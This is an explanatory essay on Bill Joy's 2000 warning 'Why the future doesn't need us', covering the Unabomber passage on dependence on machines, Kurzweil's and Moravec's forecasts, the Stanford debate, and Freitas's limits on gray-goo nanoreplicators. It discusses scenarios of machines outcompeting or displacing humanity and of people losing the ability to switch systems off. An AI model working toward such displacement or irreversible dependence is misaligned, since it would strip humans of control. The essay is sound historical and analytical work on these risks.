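# Bill Joy's Warning and the Fear of Machine Dependence and Self-Replicating Technology

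## The books, people and events behind the warning

*Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by the American computer scientist Bill Joy, was the cover story of the April 2000 issue of the technology magazine Wired. Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, which he abbreviated as GNR, could cause human extinction.

Joy's essay describes two fears. The first is that an engineered organism, a robot or a microscopic machine that copies itself could spread faster than anyone could stop it. The second is that people could become dependent on machines by handing over decisions one by one, until switching the machines off would do too much harm. For the second fear, Joy relied on a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the former mathematician and convicted murderer known as the Unabomber. The two fears differ in speed and cause, and evidence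 for one does little to support the other.

### The Unabomber and the manifesto

Kaczynski's first bomb exploded at a Chicago university in 1978. Over the next 17 years he mailed or delivered others, many of them to universities and to people connected with airlines, and the case name UNABOM came from those early targets. The FBI, in *The Unabomber* (2008), counts three people killed and 24 injured, though newspapers have usually given 23 injured. His targets also included people who worked with computers. The first person he killed, in 1985, was Hugh Scrutton, the owner of a Sacramento computer store, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested*. Another bomb gravely injured the computer scientist David Gelernter, a friend of Joy's, and Joy wrote that he could easily have been the next target.

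In 1995 Kaczynski, still unidentified, offered to stop killing if the New York Times or the Washington Post printed his manuscript of about 35,000 words in full. He gave them 90 days and said that if they refused, he would send another bomb "with intent to kill". The attorney general, Janet Reno, and the director of the FBI, Louis Freeh, recommended publication, and the two publishers agreed just before the deadline. On 19 September the Post printed the text as an eight-page section in all 850,000 copies. The Los Angeles Times reported at the time, in *Papers Publish Unabomber's Manuscript*, that the Post alone printed it, because it could distribute a separate section with every copy, and that the New York Times paid half the cost. Later accounts often say that both newspapers printed it.

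The manuscript, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), called for revolution against the industrial system. It was signed "FC", for Freedom Club, and is now usually called the manifesto. Critics said the newspapers were giving in to blackmail by publishing it. Investigators hoped a reader would recognise the author. David Kaczynski read it, suspected his brother Theodore, and gave the FBI letters and documents for comparison. On 3 April 1996, agents arrested Theodore Kaczynski at his cabin near Lincoln, Montana. He pleaded guilty in January 1998 and died in prison in 2023.

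### Two books about the successors of humanity

Joy came across Kaczynski's passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was then best known for the first reading machine for the blind. The book went on sale around the start of 1999, within months of *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* by Hans Moravec, a founder of the robotics research programme at Carnegie Mellon University. Casti (1999) reviewed both books for *Nature* in *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left* and found their stories much the same.

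Kurzweil predicted that computers would overtake the human brain in memory and processing power within about 20 years. He expected people to connect their brains directly to machines well before 2050, and eventually to copy their minds into hardware and no longer be clearly distinct from it. He based this on what he called the law of accelerating returns, in which each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next, so the interval between advances keeps shrinking. Moravec expected robots to inherit the world and thought people should welcome them as "children of our minds". He also warned that in a completely free market robot industries would price humans out of the necessities of life, though he thought governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long time, by using taxes to support people from the robots' output. Joy took his most alarming material from these two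 men, both of whom wrote as enthusiasts for technology.

The books had already started an argument before Joy joined it. On 6 March 1999 more than 300 people filled an auditorium at Indiana University for a symposium on intelligent machines, subtitled "The End of Humanity?". Rob Kling, who organised it, complained that the books never explained where superintelligent machines would come from. He pointed out that companies build machines and mostly want them for narrow tasks. According to *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* in the Los Angeles Times, Kling also said that the books overlooked people's dependence on "dumb" systems. His example was the year 2000 problem, the risk that older programs would fail when the date changed from 1999 to 2000. His point implies that a society can become dependent on machines long before any of them is intelligent.

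### The conversation at Lake Tahoe

Joy met Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998, shortly before the book came out. Both were speakers at Telecosm, a technology conference that the writer George Gilder held that year at Lake Tahoe. Dembski (2021), in *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, recalls moderating the discussion of Kurzweil's book there. Joy missed the discussion, but afterwards he was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who had been on the panel, when Kurzweil walked up and he and Searle resumed their dispute.

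Kurzweil maintained that technical progress would speed up and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle answered that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. He argued more broadly that a computer follows rules for handling symbols, whereas a brain understands what the symbols mean. Joy had always placed intelligent robots in science fiction, but in this exchange Kurzweil, who had a record of building what he imagined, was describing them as a near prospect. Whether such machines would be conscious hardly affected Joy's worry, because a machine without any inner life could still copy itself, or run a system that people had forgotten how to run.

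Kurzweil confirmed the meeting in a November 2000 talk, which he published as *The 21st Century* (2001). He said that colleagues were chiding him for the bar conversation that had led to Joy's warning, and that he had expected the exchange with Searle to be the more controversial part of it.

At the bar, Kurzweil gave Joy a partial proof of his book. It contained a passage headed "The New Luddite Challenge" (the Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s), and readers learned that Kaczynski had written it only when they turned the page. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning in this passage. He began handing the book to friends and watching their reactions as they discovered who had written the passage. Around the same time, he found Moravec's *Robot* and showed them passages from it too.

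Joy had read Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which popularized nanotechnology, in the 1980s, but physicists had since persuaded him that the technology might never work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronic circuits made from single molecules had become practical. Joy then reread the book, and this time the chapters on danger struck him more than the promises.

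Drexler's book centred on the assembler, a hypothetical machine of molecular size that would build almost any object by moving molecules into position and making them bond. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints his description of the assembler as a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. The assembler would follow instructions on a tape and could build replicas of itself.

### Why people listened to Joy

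Joy was 45 when the essay appeared and had spent his career building the systems that much of the internet ran on. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, he led the design of Berkeley Unix, a version of the Unix operating system that became standard in universities and research. So many people wanted it that he never finished his doctorate. In 1982 he left to help found Sun Microsystems, a maker of workstations and network computers, where he worked on processors and the Java programming language. He became Sun's chief scientist in 1998, as Dixon (2000) recounts in *Manifest Technology*, and Fortune magazine called him "The Edison of the Internet". He had also co-chaired a presidential commission on the future of information technology.

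The issue of Wired containing Joy's essay went on sale on 13 March 2000, at the height of the boom in internet shares. In that morning's New York Times, Markoff (2000) observed that warnings about unbridled progress had until then come mostly from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Garreau (2000) had made a similar point in the Washington Post the day before, in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, noting that the alarm came from a man who had invented much of the technology in question. Joy had not turned against computing in general, and that same month he wrote an optimistic cover article for Fortune called "Digital Wonders". He told Markoff that the Fortune article dealt with the industry's short-term questions, while the Wired essay dealt with forces that would be harder to control.

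The warning's appearance in Wired added to the surprise. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, described the magazine as having been "a cheerleader for the digital age" for most of a decade, and treated its change of tone as significant in itself. *Joy, to the World*, a hostile column in Reason, attributed the stir to Wired's skill at publicity and Joy's standing as a "techno-celebrity".

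Both explanations are about the author and the magazine, so neither shows whether Joy was right. His standing was a reason to read the essay, but less of a reason to trust his forecasts about biology or molecular machinery. He was an outsider in those fields, as he half admitted when he wrote that he came to the subject as a generalist. Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had been making apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, and that they usually insisted the next generation of technology was different.

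Joy gave talks for the rest of the year, at least one a week by Dixon's account. On 1 April 2000 he appeared with Kurzweil and Moravec at a Stanford symposium, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, organised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. That month Salon (2000) described a crowd of about 1,000 fighting for space in an auditorium to hear him, and fellow scientists who remained unconvinced. Wired gave about ten pages of its July issue to replies from 85 readers. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a forum post, expressed disappointment that most of the replies were favourable, when its writer had expected harsh criticism of the essay. The magazine's editors chose which letters to print, so the count is a poor guide to what readers thought overall.

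### Self-replication and doubling

Joy treated three very different technologies as one problem because each might produce things capable of self-replication. Self-replication is the ability of an organism, machine or program to make working copies of itself, which can then copy themselves. Numbers grow much faster when the copies can also make copies. Suppose that a machine needs one hour to build another machine. If the new machines cannot build anything, there are 11 machines after ten hours. If every new machine can build more, the total doubles each hour and reaches 2ⁿ after *n* hours. That is 1,024 machines after ten hours, a little over a million after twenty, and more than a billion after thirty.

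This kind of growth is easy to overlook at first. Kurzweil's example was the internet. Hardly anyone noticed it while it was doubling from 10,000 users to 20,000 and then to 40,000, and it seemed to come out of nowhere in the mid-1990s, when the same doubling involved tens of millions. The growth is also hard to reverse by partial measures. If someone destroys nine in ten of the 1,024 machines, about a hundred survive, and they restore the old number in less than three and a half hours. Joy contrasted this with ordinary weapons, writing that a bomb goes off once, "but one bot can become many".

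The arithmetic alone does not show that any particular replicator is dangerous, because doubling stops when the copies run short of something they need. Kurzweil compared it to the spread of rabbits in Australia, which grew explosively until resources ran out. Bacteria can double in well under an hour, yet they have not covered the planet. Any forecast of disaster therefore depends on how long one round of copying takes and how much usable material and energy the copies can reach before supplies run out or someone stops them.

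### Accident, misuse and structural harm

Joy wrote that the new technologies could produce "accidents and abuses". Analysts of artificial intelligence (AI) still divided its dangers into roughly those two categories in 2019, when Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* proposed a third, structural risk. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way that nobody intended. Misuse is the use of a system for a malicious purpose. Structural risk is the risk that a technology will cause harm by changing incentives and institutions, without any single accident or wrongdoer as the cause.

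A brake failure that kills a driver is an accident, and driving into a crowd on purpose is misuse. But suppose families buy cars for convenience, shops move to the edge of town because customers can drive there, and the bus company closes routes that have lost their passengers. People without cars are then stranded, although no machine has failed and nobody meant any harm. GovAI's summary of *Thinking About Risks From AI* gives the example that AI might destabilise nuclear deterrence in ways that fit neither of these older categories.

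The boundaries are not sharp. In a comment under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested a test based on blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still hold Boeing responsible, whereas "structural" implies that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Real disasters often mix carelessness, malice and bad incentives, so the label depends on which cause someone thinks mattered most.

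Even so, the distinction separates Joy's two fears fairly well. Runaway copying would begin with an accident, such as an escape from a laboratory, or with misuse, such as a deliberate release. Drift into dependence could happen without either. Each step in Kaczynski's scenario is a reasonable choice for whoever takes it, and he wrote that he was not suggesting that people would hand over power voluntarily or that machines would seize it. Joy had no separate term for this kind of harm, but he came close when he wrote that a series of small and "individually sensible" advances could add up to great danger. He was describing the replicating technologies, which he thought commercial competition was driving forward. Structural pressure may therefore also contribute to runaway copying by making an accident or attack more likely.

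## Bill Joy's essay of April 2000

Joy wrote his essay as a personal account that moves between conversations, books and episodes from his career, so its argument is spread across widely separated passages. The argument starts from self-replication and ends with a demand that scientists give up some kinds of research. Many of the steps in between rely on a comparison with the atomic bomb.

### From self-replication to relinquishment

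Joy called self-replication a "dangerous amplifying factor". He had worked for 25 years on computer networks, where messages that generate more messages can disable a machine or bring down a service. He considered that a nuisance, but copies made of living cells or molecular machinery would do their damage outside the computer. Markoff listed the disasters Joy had in mind: an engineered disease that kills selectively, a microscopic replicator that escapes or is released (the gray goo disaster), and superintelligent machines that compete with people for resources.

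A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which are rare and closely guarded, and producing them takes large plants. Joy thought that chemical and biological weapons programmes had also tended to need large-scale work. He argued that GNR technologies would need neither rare materials nor large plants. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Self-replication makes this more plausible, because someone who wants a trillion copies of a virus only has to make one that works.

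If Joy was right about this, individuals and small groups could soon do what only states had been able to do. He retold Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist releases a disease to avenge his murdered family, and added that people were lucky Kaczynski had been a mathematician. Hans Moravec was doubtful. In a talk transcribed at organism.earth, he said that engineered diseases would most likely come from a well-funded military laboratory, and that the world would then mobilise a thousand times as many people to fight the disease as had created it.

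Experience in the 1990s supports Moravec. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet it killed nobody when it sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993. Knowing how to make a pathogen is only part of the work, since someone also has to grow it, keep it alive and spread it. But Joy's claim was about the future, and a failure in 1993 is weak evidence about how hard the same work will be after equipment has become cheaper over several decades.

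Joy also thought GNR technologies would be harder to control because companies were developing them for profit, whereas governments had developed the older weapons, largely in military laboratories. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, had at least begun as a race against an enemy who might build one first. Joy saw no such enemy in 2000, only commercial competition, habit and curiosity. He told Markoff that he doubted anyone could restrain development in the commercial world.

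Joy then considered whether people could protect themselves. Some writers had suggested settling other planets, but Joy pointed out that most of humanity would stay behind and that the dangers might follow the settlers. Drexler had proposed an "active shield", a population of defensive nanomachines that would attack dangerous replicators as an immune system attacks germs. Joy objected that such a shield might turn on the living things it was supposed to protect, as the immune system does in an autoimmune disease. He thought shields against engineered organisms and robots would have similar side effects, "at least as dangerous" as the original threat. He concluded that the only realistic alternative was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

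This is an argument by elimination, so it works only if Joy considered every option and was right to reject each one. His case against defences is the weakest part. It is a good objection to a shield of self-directed nanomachines, which might itself run out of control, but a poor one to a vaccine or a stockpile of protective masks. Those might arrive too late or work badly, but they would not be as dangerous as the disease.

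### The atomic bomb as a precedent

Fear of a German bomb had started the Manhattan Project, but the physicists carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested the first bomb that July. Joy concluded that a project can gather so much momentum that nobody stops it when its original reason disappears. It also troubled him that the physicists had gone ahead after worrying that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. By his account, a revised calculation had put that risk at three in a million.

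Joy wrote especially about J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. In November 1945 Oppenheimer was still defending the scientist's belief that knowledge is good in itself. He then helped write the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed that an international agency take over the dangerous parts of nuclear work from national governments. Joy described this as a form of relinquishment. The American financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch had added penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later.

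Joy, following the historian Richard Rhodes, conceded that Stalin would almost certainly have rejected any version. Joy concluded from the episode that the chance to prevent an arms race had been brief, and that scientists working on GNR should act before their own chance passed.

The comparison supports Joy's warning better than it supports his remedy. The plan failed even though only one country had the bomb in 1946 and inspectors would have been looking for uranium mines and enormous plants. By Joy's own account, inspectors would have far less to look for with GNR. Moravec made this point in reply to him at Stanford, saying that the possibility of stopping the technologies was "essentially zero" because they needed no special materials and people could develop them on a small scale. The American decision to abandon biological weapons was a more encouraging precedent for Joy. Markoff reported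 that Joy accepted that checking compliance in the new fields would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics.

### Two fears and one remedy

Before discussing replicators, Joy describes his meeting with Kurzweil, reprints Kaczynski's passage about dependence on machines, and cites Moravec's prediction that robots would defeat humans in economic competition. Joy took these worries to his friend Danny Hillis, a founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, who answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis meant this as reassurance, but Kaczynski's passage had warned about exactly this kind of gradual adjustment.

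Joy then changes the subject and asks why more people are not worried. He answers that they have not noticed how the new technologies differ from the old ones. The difference he gives is self-replication. Nearly all the dangers he describes from there on involve replicators, and he writes that "most of all the power of destructive self-replication" should make people hesitate. Even when he comments on the Kaczynski passage, which he treats as a case of unintended consequences, his examples are organisms that multiply: bacteria that became resistant to antibiotics and mosquitoes that became resistant to the insecticide DDT.

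His treatment of robots shifts in the same way. In the opening pages, he describes them as machines that people might come to rely on. Later, he warns that an intelligent robot would be "only a small step" from a robot species that makes copies of itself. Within days of the essay's publication, The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) reported that sensationalists had pounced on the Kaczynski quotation, although Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication.

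Relinquishment suits that main concern. Researchers could choose not to work out the design of a lethal virus, and if nobody else discovers it, their restraint prevents the disaster. But a bank that lets software approve its loans might, after ten years, employ nobody who could do the job without it, even though nobody had discovered anything dangerous and nothing had copied itself. Joy wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, but such a code would give the bank's programmers no reason to refuse the work. To avoid the dependence, the bank would have to keep some employees practiced at approving loans or limit what the software may decide, and Joy proposed nothing of that sort.

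Joy's remedy, relinquishment, covers one version of the dependence argument. Kaczynski begins his passage by supposing that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. If researchers never built them, that version could not come true. People would still depend on the "dumb" systems that Rob Kling had described in 1999. Joy returned to dependence near the end of the essay, where he quoted Henry David Thoreau's complaint that people do not ride on the railroad, "it rides upon us", and asked which was to be master. He did not propose a way to address this slower danger.

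Commercial pressure is the step in Joy's main argument that applies most directly to both fears. Competition that pushes one company to develop a machine also pushes others to rely on it. His claims about rare materials and small groups do not apply to dependence.

### The odds of extinction

Joy wrote that the philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and that Kurzweil saw "a better than even chance of making it through". Kurzweil's estimate is of the chance of survival rather than extinction, so it is consistent with a risk of disaster anywhere from zero to just under 50 percent.

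Joy also left out the period that Leslie's 30 percent figure covers. In *The End of the World* (1996), Leslie estimated the risk over the next five centuries. If the risk is the same in every century and *s* is the chance of surviving one of them, then *s*⁵ = 0.7, so *s* is about 0.93 and the risk is about 7 percent per century. On that assumption, a reader who took the 30 percent as a forecast for the 21st century would overestimate the risk implied by Leslie's figure more than fourfold.

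Neither number came from a calculation about GNR. Leslie's covered many other dangers, including nuclear war, and Kurzweil's was an impression, to which he added that people had always accused him of optimism. Nobody can check such estimates against past extinctions of technological species, because there is no record of any. The estimates show that two people who had thought about the subject took extinction seriously, but not that replicators were the most likely cause. Joy's case for relinquishment does not depend on their precision.

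### Computers and intelligent robots by 2030

Joy expected circuits made from single molecules to keep computers improving at the pace of Moore's law for another 30 years. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months to two years. He wrote that by 2030 manufacturers would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That figure is based on the faster rate, since doubling every 18 months gives 20 doublings in 30 years, and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Doubling every two years gives only 15 doublings, or a gain of about 33,000 times.

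Moravec told the Stanford audience that robots then had about 1,000 MIPS of computing power, or a billion instructions per second, which he compared to a guppy's brain. A million times that is 10¹⁵ operations per second. The computer scientist John Koza reached the same figure for the human brain by assuming a trillion neural connections that each work a thousand times per second, according to Craig Kaplan's notes on the symposium in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000). Neuroscientists usually estimate at least a hundred times as many connections, so the match is only a rough guide to what Joy meant by "human-level computing power".

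Computing in 2026 is close to Joy's target when measured with the short, imprecise numbers that are good enough for many AI programs, but well short of it when measured with ordinary 32-bit numbers. A top graphics card for personal computers, on sale since 2025, performs more than 10¹⁵ calculations per second with the former and about 10¹⁴ with the latter. Manufacturers reached these speeds by continuing to shrink silicon transistors and placing thousands of simple processors side by side on one chip. Joy had expected the gains to come from molecular electronics, which stayed in the laboratory.

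Joy wrote that these advances seemed to make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. His date for machine intelligence now looks reasonable. By late 2026 AI programs can carry out long pieces of professional work in software and mathematics with little help. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected people to realise in ten years that they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity", in a conversation published in June (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). The singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence makes change too fast for people to follow. Hassabis thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster.

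Robot bodies have developed more slowly than programs. Moravec told the same audience that he planned to have a vacuum cleaner that could map a house before 2010, and he was roughly right. He also thought robots that could do many kinds of household chores might arrive as soon as 2010, but they are still uncommon in late 2026.

The robot species remains much further away, and Joy's "small step" left out most of the difficulty. Robots are built in factories that rely on mines, chip plants and thousands of suppliers. Even a robot that could think as well as an engineer would need all of these to make another robot, while a program needs only another computer to run on.

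### The Stanford symposium

The other speakers at the symposium on 1 April 2000 challenged Joy's forecast and his remedy. Douglas Hofstadter had invited Kurzweil, Joy, Moravec, Koza and John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms (programs that improve by a process modelled on evolution). The remaining speakers were Kevin Kelly of Wired, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle and Frank Drake, an astronomer who searched for signals from other civilisations. The Integrity Papers put the crowd at 700 to 800. People who could not get into the hall filled another room, where they watched on video.

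Hofstadter told the audience that he had deliberately chosen speakers who already accepted that machines might have something like minds, because he did not want to spend the day on whether a computer could be conscious. *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, by an audience member writing as csy, reports his admission that there were no "serious naysayers" among them. The speakers' agreement that intelligent machines would eventually arrive therefore does not show what scientists in general believed.

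Hofstadter described two routes by which the planet could be destroyed. On the "High IQ" route, intelligent machines would take over, and on the "Low IQ" route, mindless nanomachines would consume everything. Neither route included gradual dependence on machines, although the passage about it was by then the most notorious part of Joy's essay.

Joy repeated his contrast between weapons that need rare materials and weapons that need mainly knowledge. He told the audience that science had always valued free information, but that the Romans had understood that a just law applied too rigidly could produce the greatest injustice. He said scientists should accept some restraint and "avoid the democratization of evil". The speech impressed csy, who still could not tell what form the restraint would take. When Merkle called for more research into whether nanotechnology would favour attackers or defenders,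 Joy asked him which side biological weapons favoured, and Merkle said he was not sure.

Holland thought that intelligent machines would come eventually, but not by 2100. He argued that faster chips would not be enough because progress in software had not followed Moore's law. He gave the example of Go, a board game with so many more possible positions than chess that extra speed alone would hardly help. Holland asked Joy, who was known for his work on an operating system, how far operating systems had advanced in 30 years. Joy answered that their function was fixed. Holland also said that predictions 30 years ahead had always proved wrong unless a strong theory supported them.

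Holland's reasoning has held up better than his timetable. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go using neural networks trained on human games and on games it played against itself. Better software was indeed necessary, but the new methods also relied on enormous computing power, and engineers made them work without the strong theory of intelligence that Holland thought a long forecast required.

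Kelly objected that new species rarely replace old ones. In his text of the talk, he argues that most new species find or create a place of their own, and that most extinctions have other causes, such as climate change, comets or "self inflicted troubles". He expected thinking machines to be as different from people as a calculator is, and he wanted their makers to raise them like children, with good values, before letting them go. His argument addresses Moravec's prediction that robots would outcompete people. It does much less to answer Joy, because the engineered plague Joy warned of would be one of Kelly's self-inflicted troubles.

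Joy had few allies on the panel. Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil read out an invented press release in which Joy gave up all software and hardware work because it might harm the world, and the audience laughed. According to The Integrity Papers, Kurzweil conceded within half an hour that completely unrestrained research was probably naive and that some caution was wise. The Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called the event the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years. The institute had an interest in the matter, since it promoted nanotechnology and Merkle was associated with it.

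### Letters, comparisons and attacks

The first reactions appeared within days of publication. Trei (2000), in *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, urged readers of a mailing list on politics and technology to take the essay seriously, because Joy was not a crank and had "reputation capital to burn". The post's title contained the complaint civil libertarians would make, that Joy's remedy meant restricting what people could study.

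Most of the letters Wired printed that July were favourable, but they overstate the support for Joy's proposal because they often praised him for raising the question rather than agreeing with his answer. In the extracts that *Responses to Joy in Wired* reproduces, the novelist Bruce Sterling was glad to see a computer expert step up in public "like a responsible adult" and confess a moral crisis. The publisher Tim O'Reilly wished that political leaders would be as moved by the essay as Edmund Burke had been by a speech of the painter Joshua Reynolds. Kurzweil wrote that he and Joy disagreed only about how broad relinquishment should be, and he favoured giving up particular dangerous work rather than whole fields.

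Admirers also compared the essay with the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which warned President Franklin Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible. In both, a famous insider warned the public or the government of a danger few people understood. But their purposes were nearly opposite. Einstein's letter urged the American government to support and speed up research on nuclear chain reactions, partly because Germany might be pursuing it too, while Joy wanted the research he warned about to stop. The same concern about rivals leads many people to doubt that relinquishment could work, because a country that holds back cannot be sure that others will.

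The argument continued the next year, when George Gilder, whose conference had brought Joy and Kurzweil together, and Richard Vigilante attacked the essay in the March 2001 issue of The American Spectator. According to the magazine's summary, as reported by the Foresight Institute, they complained that Joy wanted "to call the police" on science, technology and the industry that had made him rich. Kurzweil published a long response that partly agreed with each side.

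Some later critics have blamed the essay for helping to end the optimism of the 1990s. In *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, Pethokoukis suggests that fears like Joy's may be one reason the American government's nanotechnology programme never pursued Drexler's molecular machines. The effect of those fears is hard to separate from that of the doubts many scientists already had about whether such machines could work.

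### What Joy did afterwards

Joy ended his essay by saying that he would keep working to make software more reliable, but could imagine a day when he would feel morally obliged to stop. He left Sun in 2003 and joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in 2005, where he invested in clean energy. In October 2005 he and Kurzweil wrote "Recipe for Destruction", a New York Times article criticising the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. The article applied Joy's principle to a single piece of dangerous information, and he and Kurzweil could agree at that scale.

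Joy's tone had softened by the time he spoke at TED. In *Bill Joy At TED*, Danaylov (2010) contrasts the essay's call for relinquishment with Joy's later message that people cannot choose the future but can steer it.

More recently, Joy gave a talk to a group of computer science entrepreneurs at Berkeley about computing from 1975 to 2025 and beyond. The announcement, CSGE's *50 Years of Advancements*, lists him as an investor in and unpaid adviser to the company Nodra.AI. Joy promised to discuss managing technology, climate change, and "the future of scientific and AI computing". The description lists the Wired essay among his credits but contains no warning about AI and no call for relinquishment.

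By then such warnings had become common among people who build or finance AI. In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a New York Times interview in which Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called AI a grave threat to jobs and human life. Gates said that dealing with the risks should be "the world's top priority" and accused the technology industry of knowingly playing them down.

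## Self-replicating nanomachines: the feared spread and the doubts that they can be built

### One machine in a bottle

Joy took the idea of gray goo from *Engines of Creation*, in which Drexler estimated how fast assemblers could multiply. Drexler calculated that an assembler with several arms, a tape reader and a small computer would need fewer than 150 million atoms, then raised the figure to a billion to allow for error. At a million atoms per second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as quickly as a bacterium divides in good conditions.

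Drexler then imagined one such machine floating in a bottle of chemicals. At one copy every 1,000 seconds, a machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. If the copies also make copies, the total doubles 36 times to 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints the passage, in which Drexler adds that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day. After ten hours they would weigh only about 1.5 milligrams, if their atoms are as heavy as carbon. They would pass a ton after about 18 hours and outweigh the Earth before the end of the second day.

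Drexler noted that the bottle would run dry long before that, so the supply of materials sets one limit. He and his colleagues later described a version in which the machine floats in a "special chemical bath" that supplies its fuel and raw materials, and builds each copy in a sealed vacuum inside itself. The arithmetic also assumes that every machine keeps copying itself indefinitely. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, thought that real replicators would wear out after some number of copies or that their owners would switch them to other work.

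In the gray goo disaster, self-replicating machines use living things as raw material instead of a bottle of chemicals. Drexler imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that could blow about like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He thought this could begin with a simple laboratory accident. Joy added "Oops" after quoting the passage.

A machine that did this would have to be far more capable than the one in the bottle. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the dangers of molecular manufacturing, listed five abilities that such a tiny machine would need. It would have to move around, protect itself from sunlight and stray chemicals, carry a complete blueprint of itself, break down whatever it found into simple ingredients, and build copies of itself from them. The machine in the bottle does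 not have to travel or break down a leaf, because a chemist has already prepared its ingredients.

### Heat as a speed limit

In April 2000, the month of Joy's essay, Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first attempt to quantify the disaster. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), he assumed that someone could build such machines and calculated how fast they could spread. "Ecophagy" is his word for eating the environment.

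The smallest machine he thought plausible would have about 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds. He estimated the mass of all living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, of which about 23 percent is carbon, the main ingredient of the diamond-like machines Drexler had designed. If nothing else limited them, the descendants of one machine would use up that carbon in about two hours.

Distance would be the first limit on nanomachines released from a single place. Drifting on a wind of 10 metres per second, they would take about a month to reach the far side of the world. That delay would help against an accident in one laboratory, but much less against an attack with many release points. Freitas estimates that 10,000 evenly spaced releases would cut the time to about six hours, and a million to 40 minutes.

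Shortages of particular elements would slow the copying but not stop it. Drexler's published designs used a lot of sulfur, which is scarce in both living things and rock, and waiting for enough of it could make each round of copying take up to 41 times as long. A machine that normally copied itself in 100 seconds could then need a little over an hour, though a careful designer might use less sulfur. Energy would do more to limit where the machines could operate. Plants and animals contain plenty of chemical energy, but ordinary rock contains very little, so the machines could not consume the planet.

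Freitas found that waste heat sets a tighter limit. Taking molecules apart and reassembling them gives off heat. He used Drexler's estimate of about 100 megajoules per kilogram, roughly five times the heat from burning a kilogram of dry wood. At that rate, converting all living matter would release about 5 × 10²³ joules.

The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if it becomes warmer. Freitas used the Stefan-Boltzmann law, which relates the power *P* that a surface radiates to its absolute temperature *T*:

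P = 4πR²εσT⁴

Here *R* is the Earth's radius, *ε* measures how well its surface radiates, and *σ* is a physical constant. In Freitas's simplified model, which ignores greenhouse gases, sunlight alone keeps the surface at 281 kelvins, or about 8°C. If the surface warms by 4°C, it radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more, some 500 times the power that people use today. Dividing 5 × 10²³ joules by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months, which Freitas rounded to 20.

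Faster machines would burn the plants they feed on long before they could use them. If the last doubling took 1,000 seconds, as in Drexler's example, the Earth's surface would reach about 2,000 kelvins. Even if the machines could keep working up to the boiling point of water, the last doubling would still take about 12 days.

By the same figure of 100 megajoules, making three or four grams of machines in Drexler's bottle would give off enough heat to bring a litre of water from room temperature to the boil. At Drexler's rate of copying, that would happen after about 13 hours, when the machines had used less than half of one percent of the bottle's contents. Unless someone cooled the bottle, heat would stop the machines before they ran out of materials.

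### How much warning there would be

Waste heat would also make the machines detectable. Freitas recommended using infrared satellites to look for unexplained hot spots, and he argued that a spread slow enough to add only 4°C would leave plenty of time to respond. He described 4°C as near the threshold at which climatologists would notice the warming immediately, which is a cautious assumption because they routinely track changes of about a tenth of a degree in the global average. A much slower spread might escape thermal detection, but it would take many years, and new plant growth could replace some of what the machines consumed.

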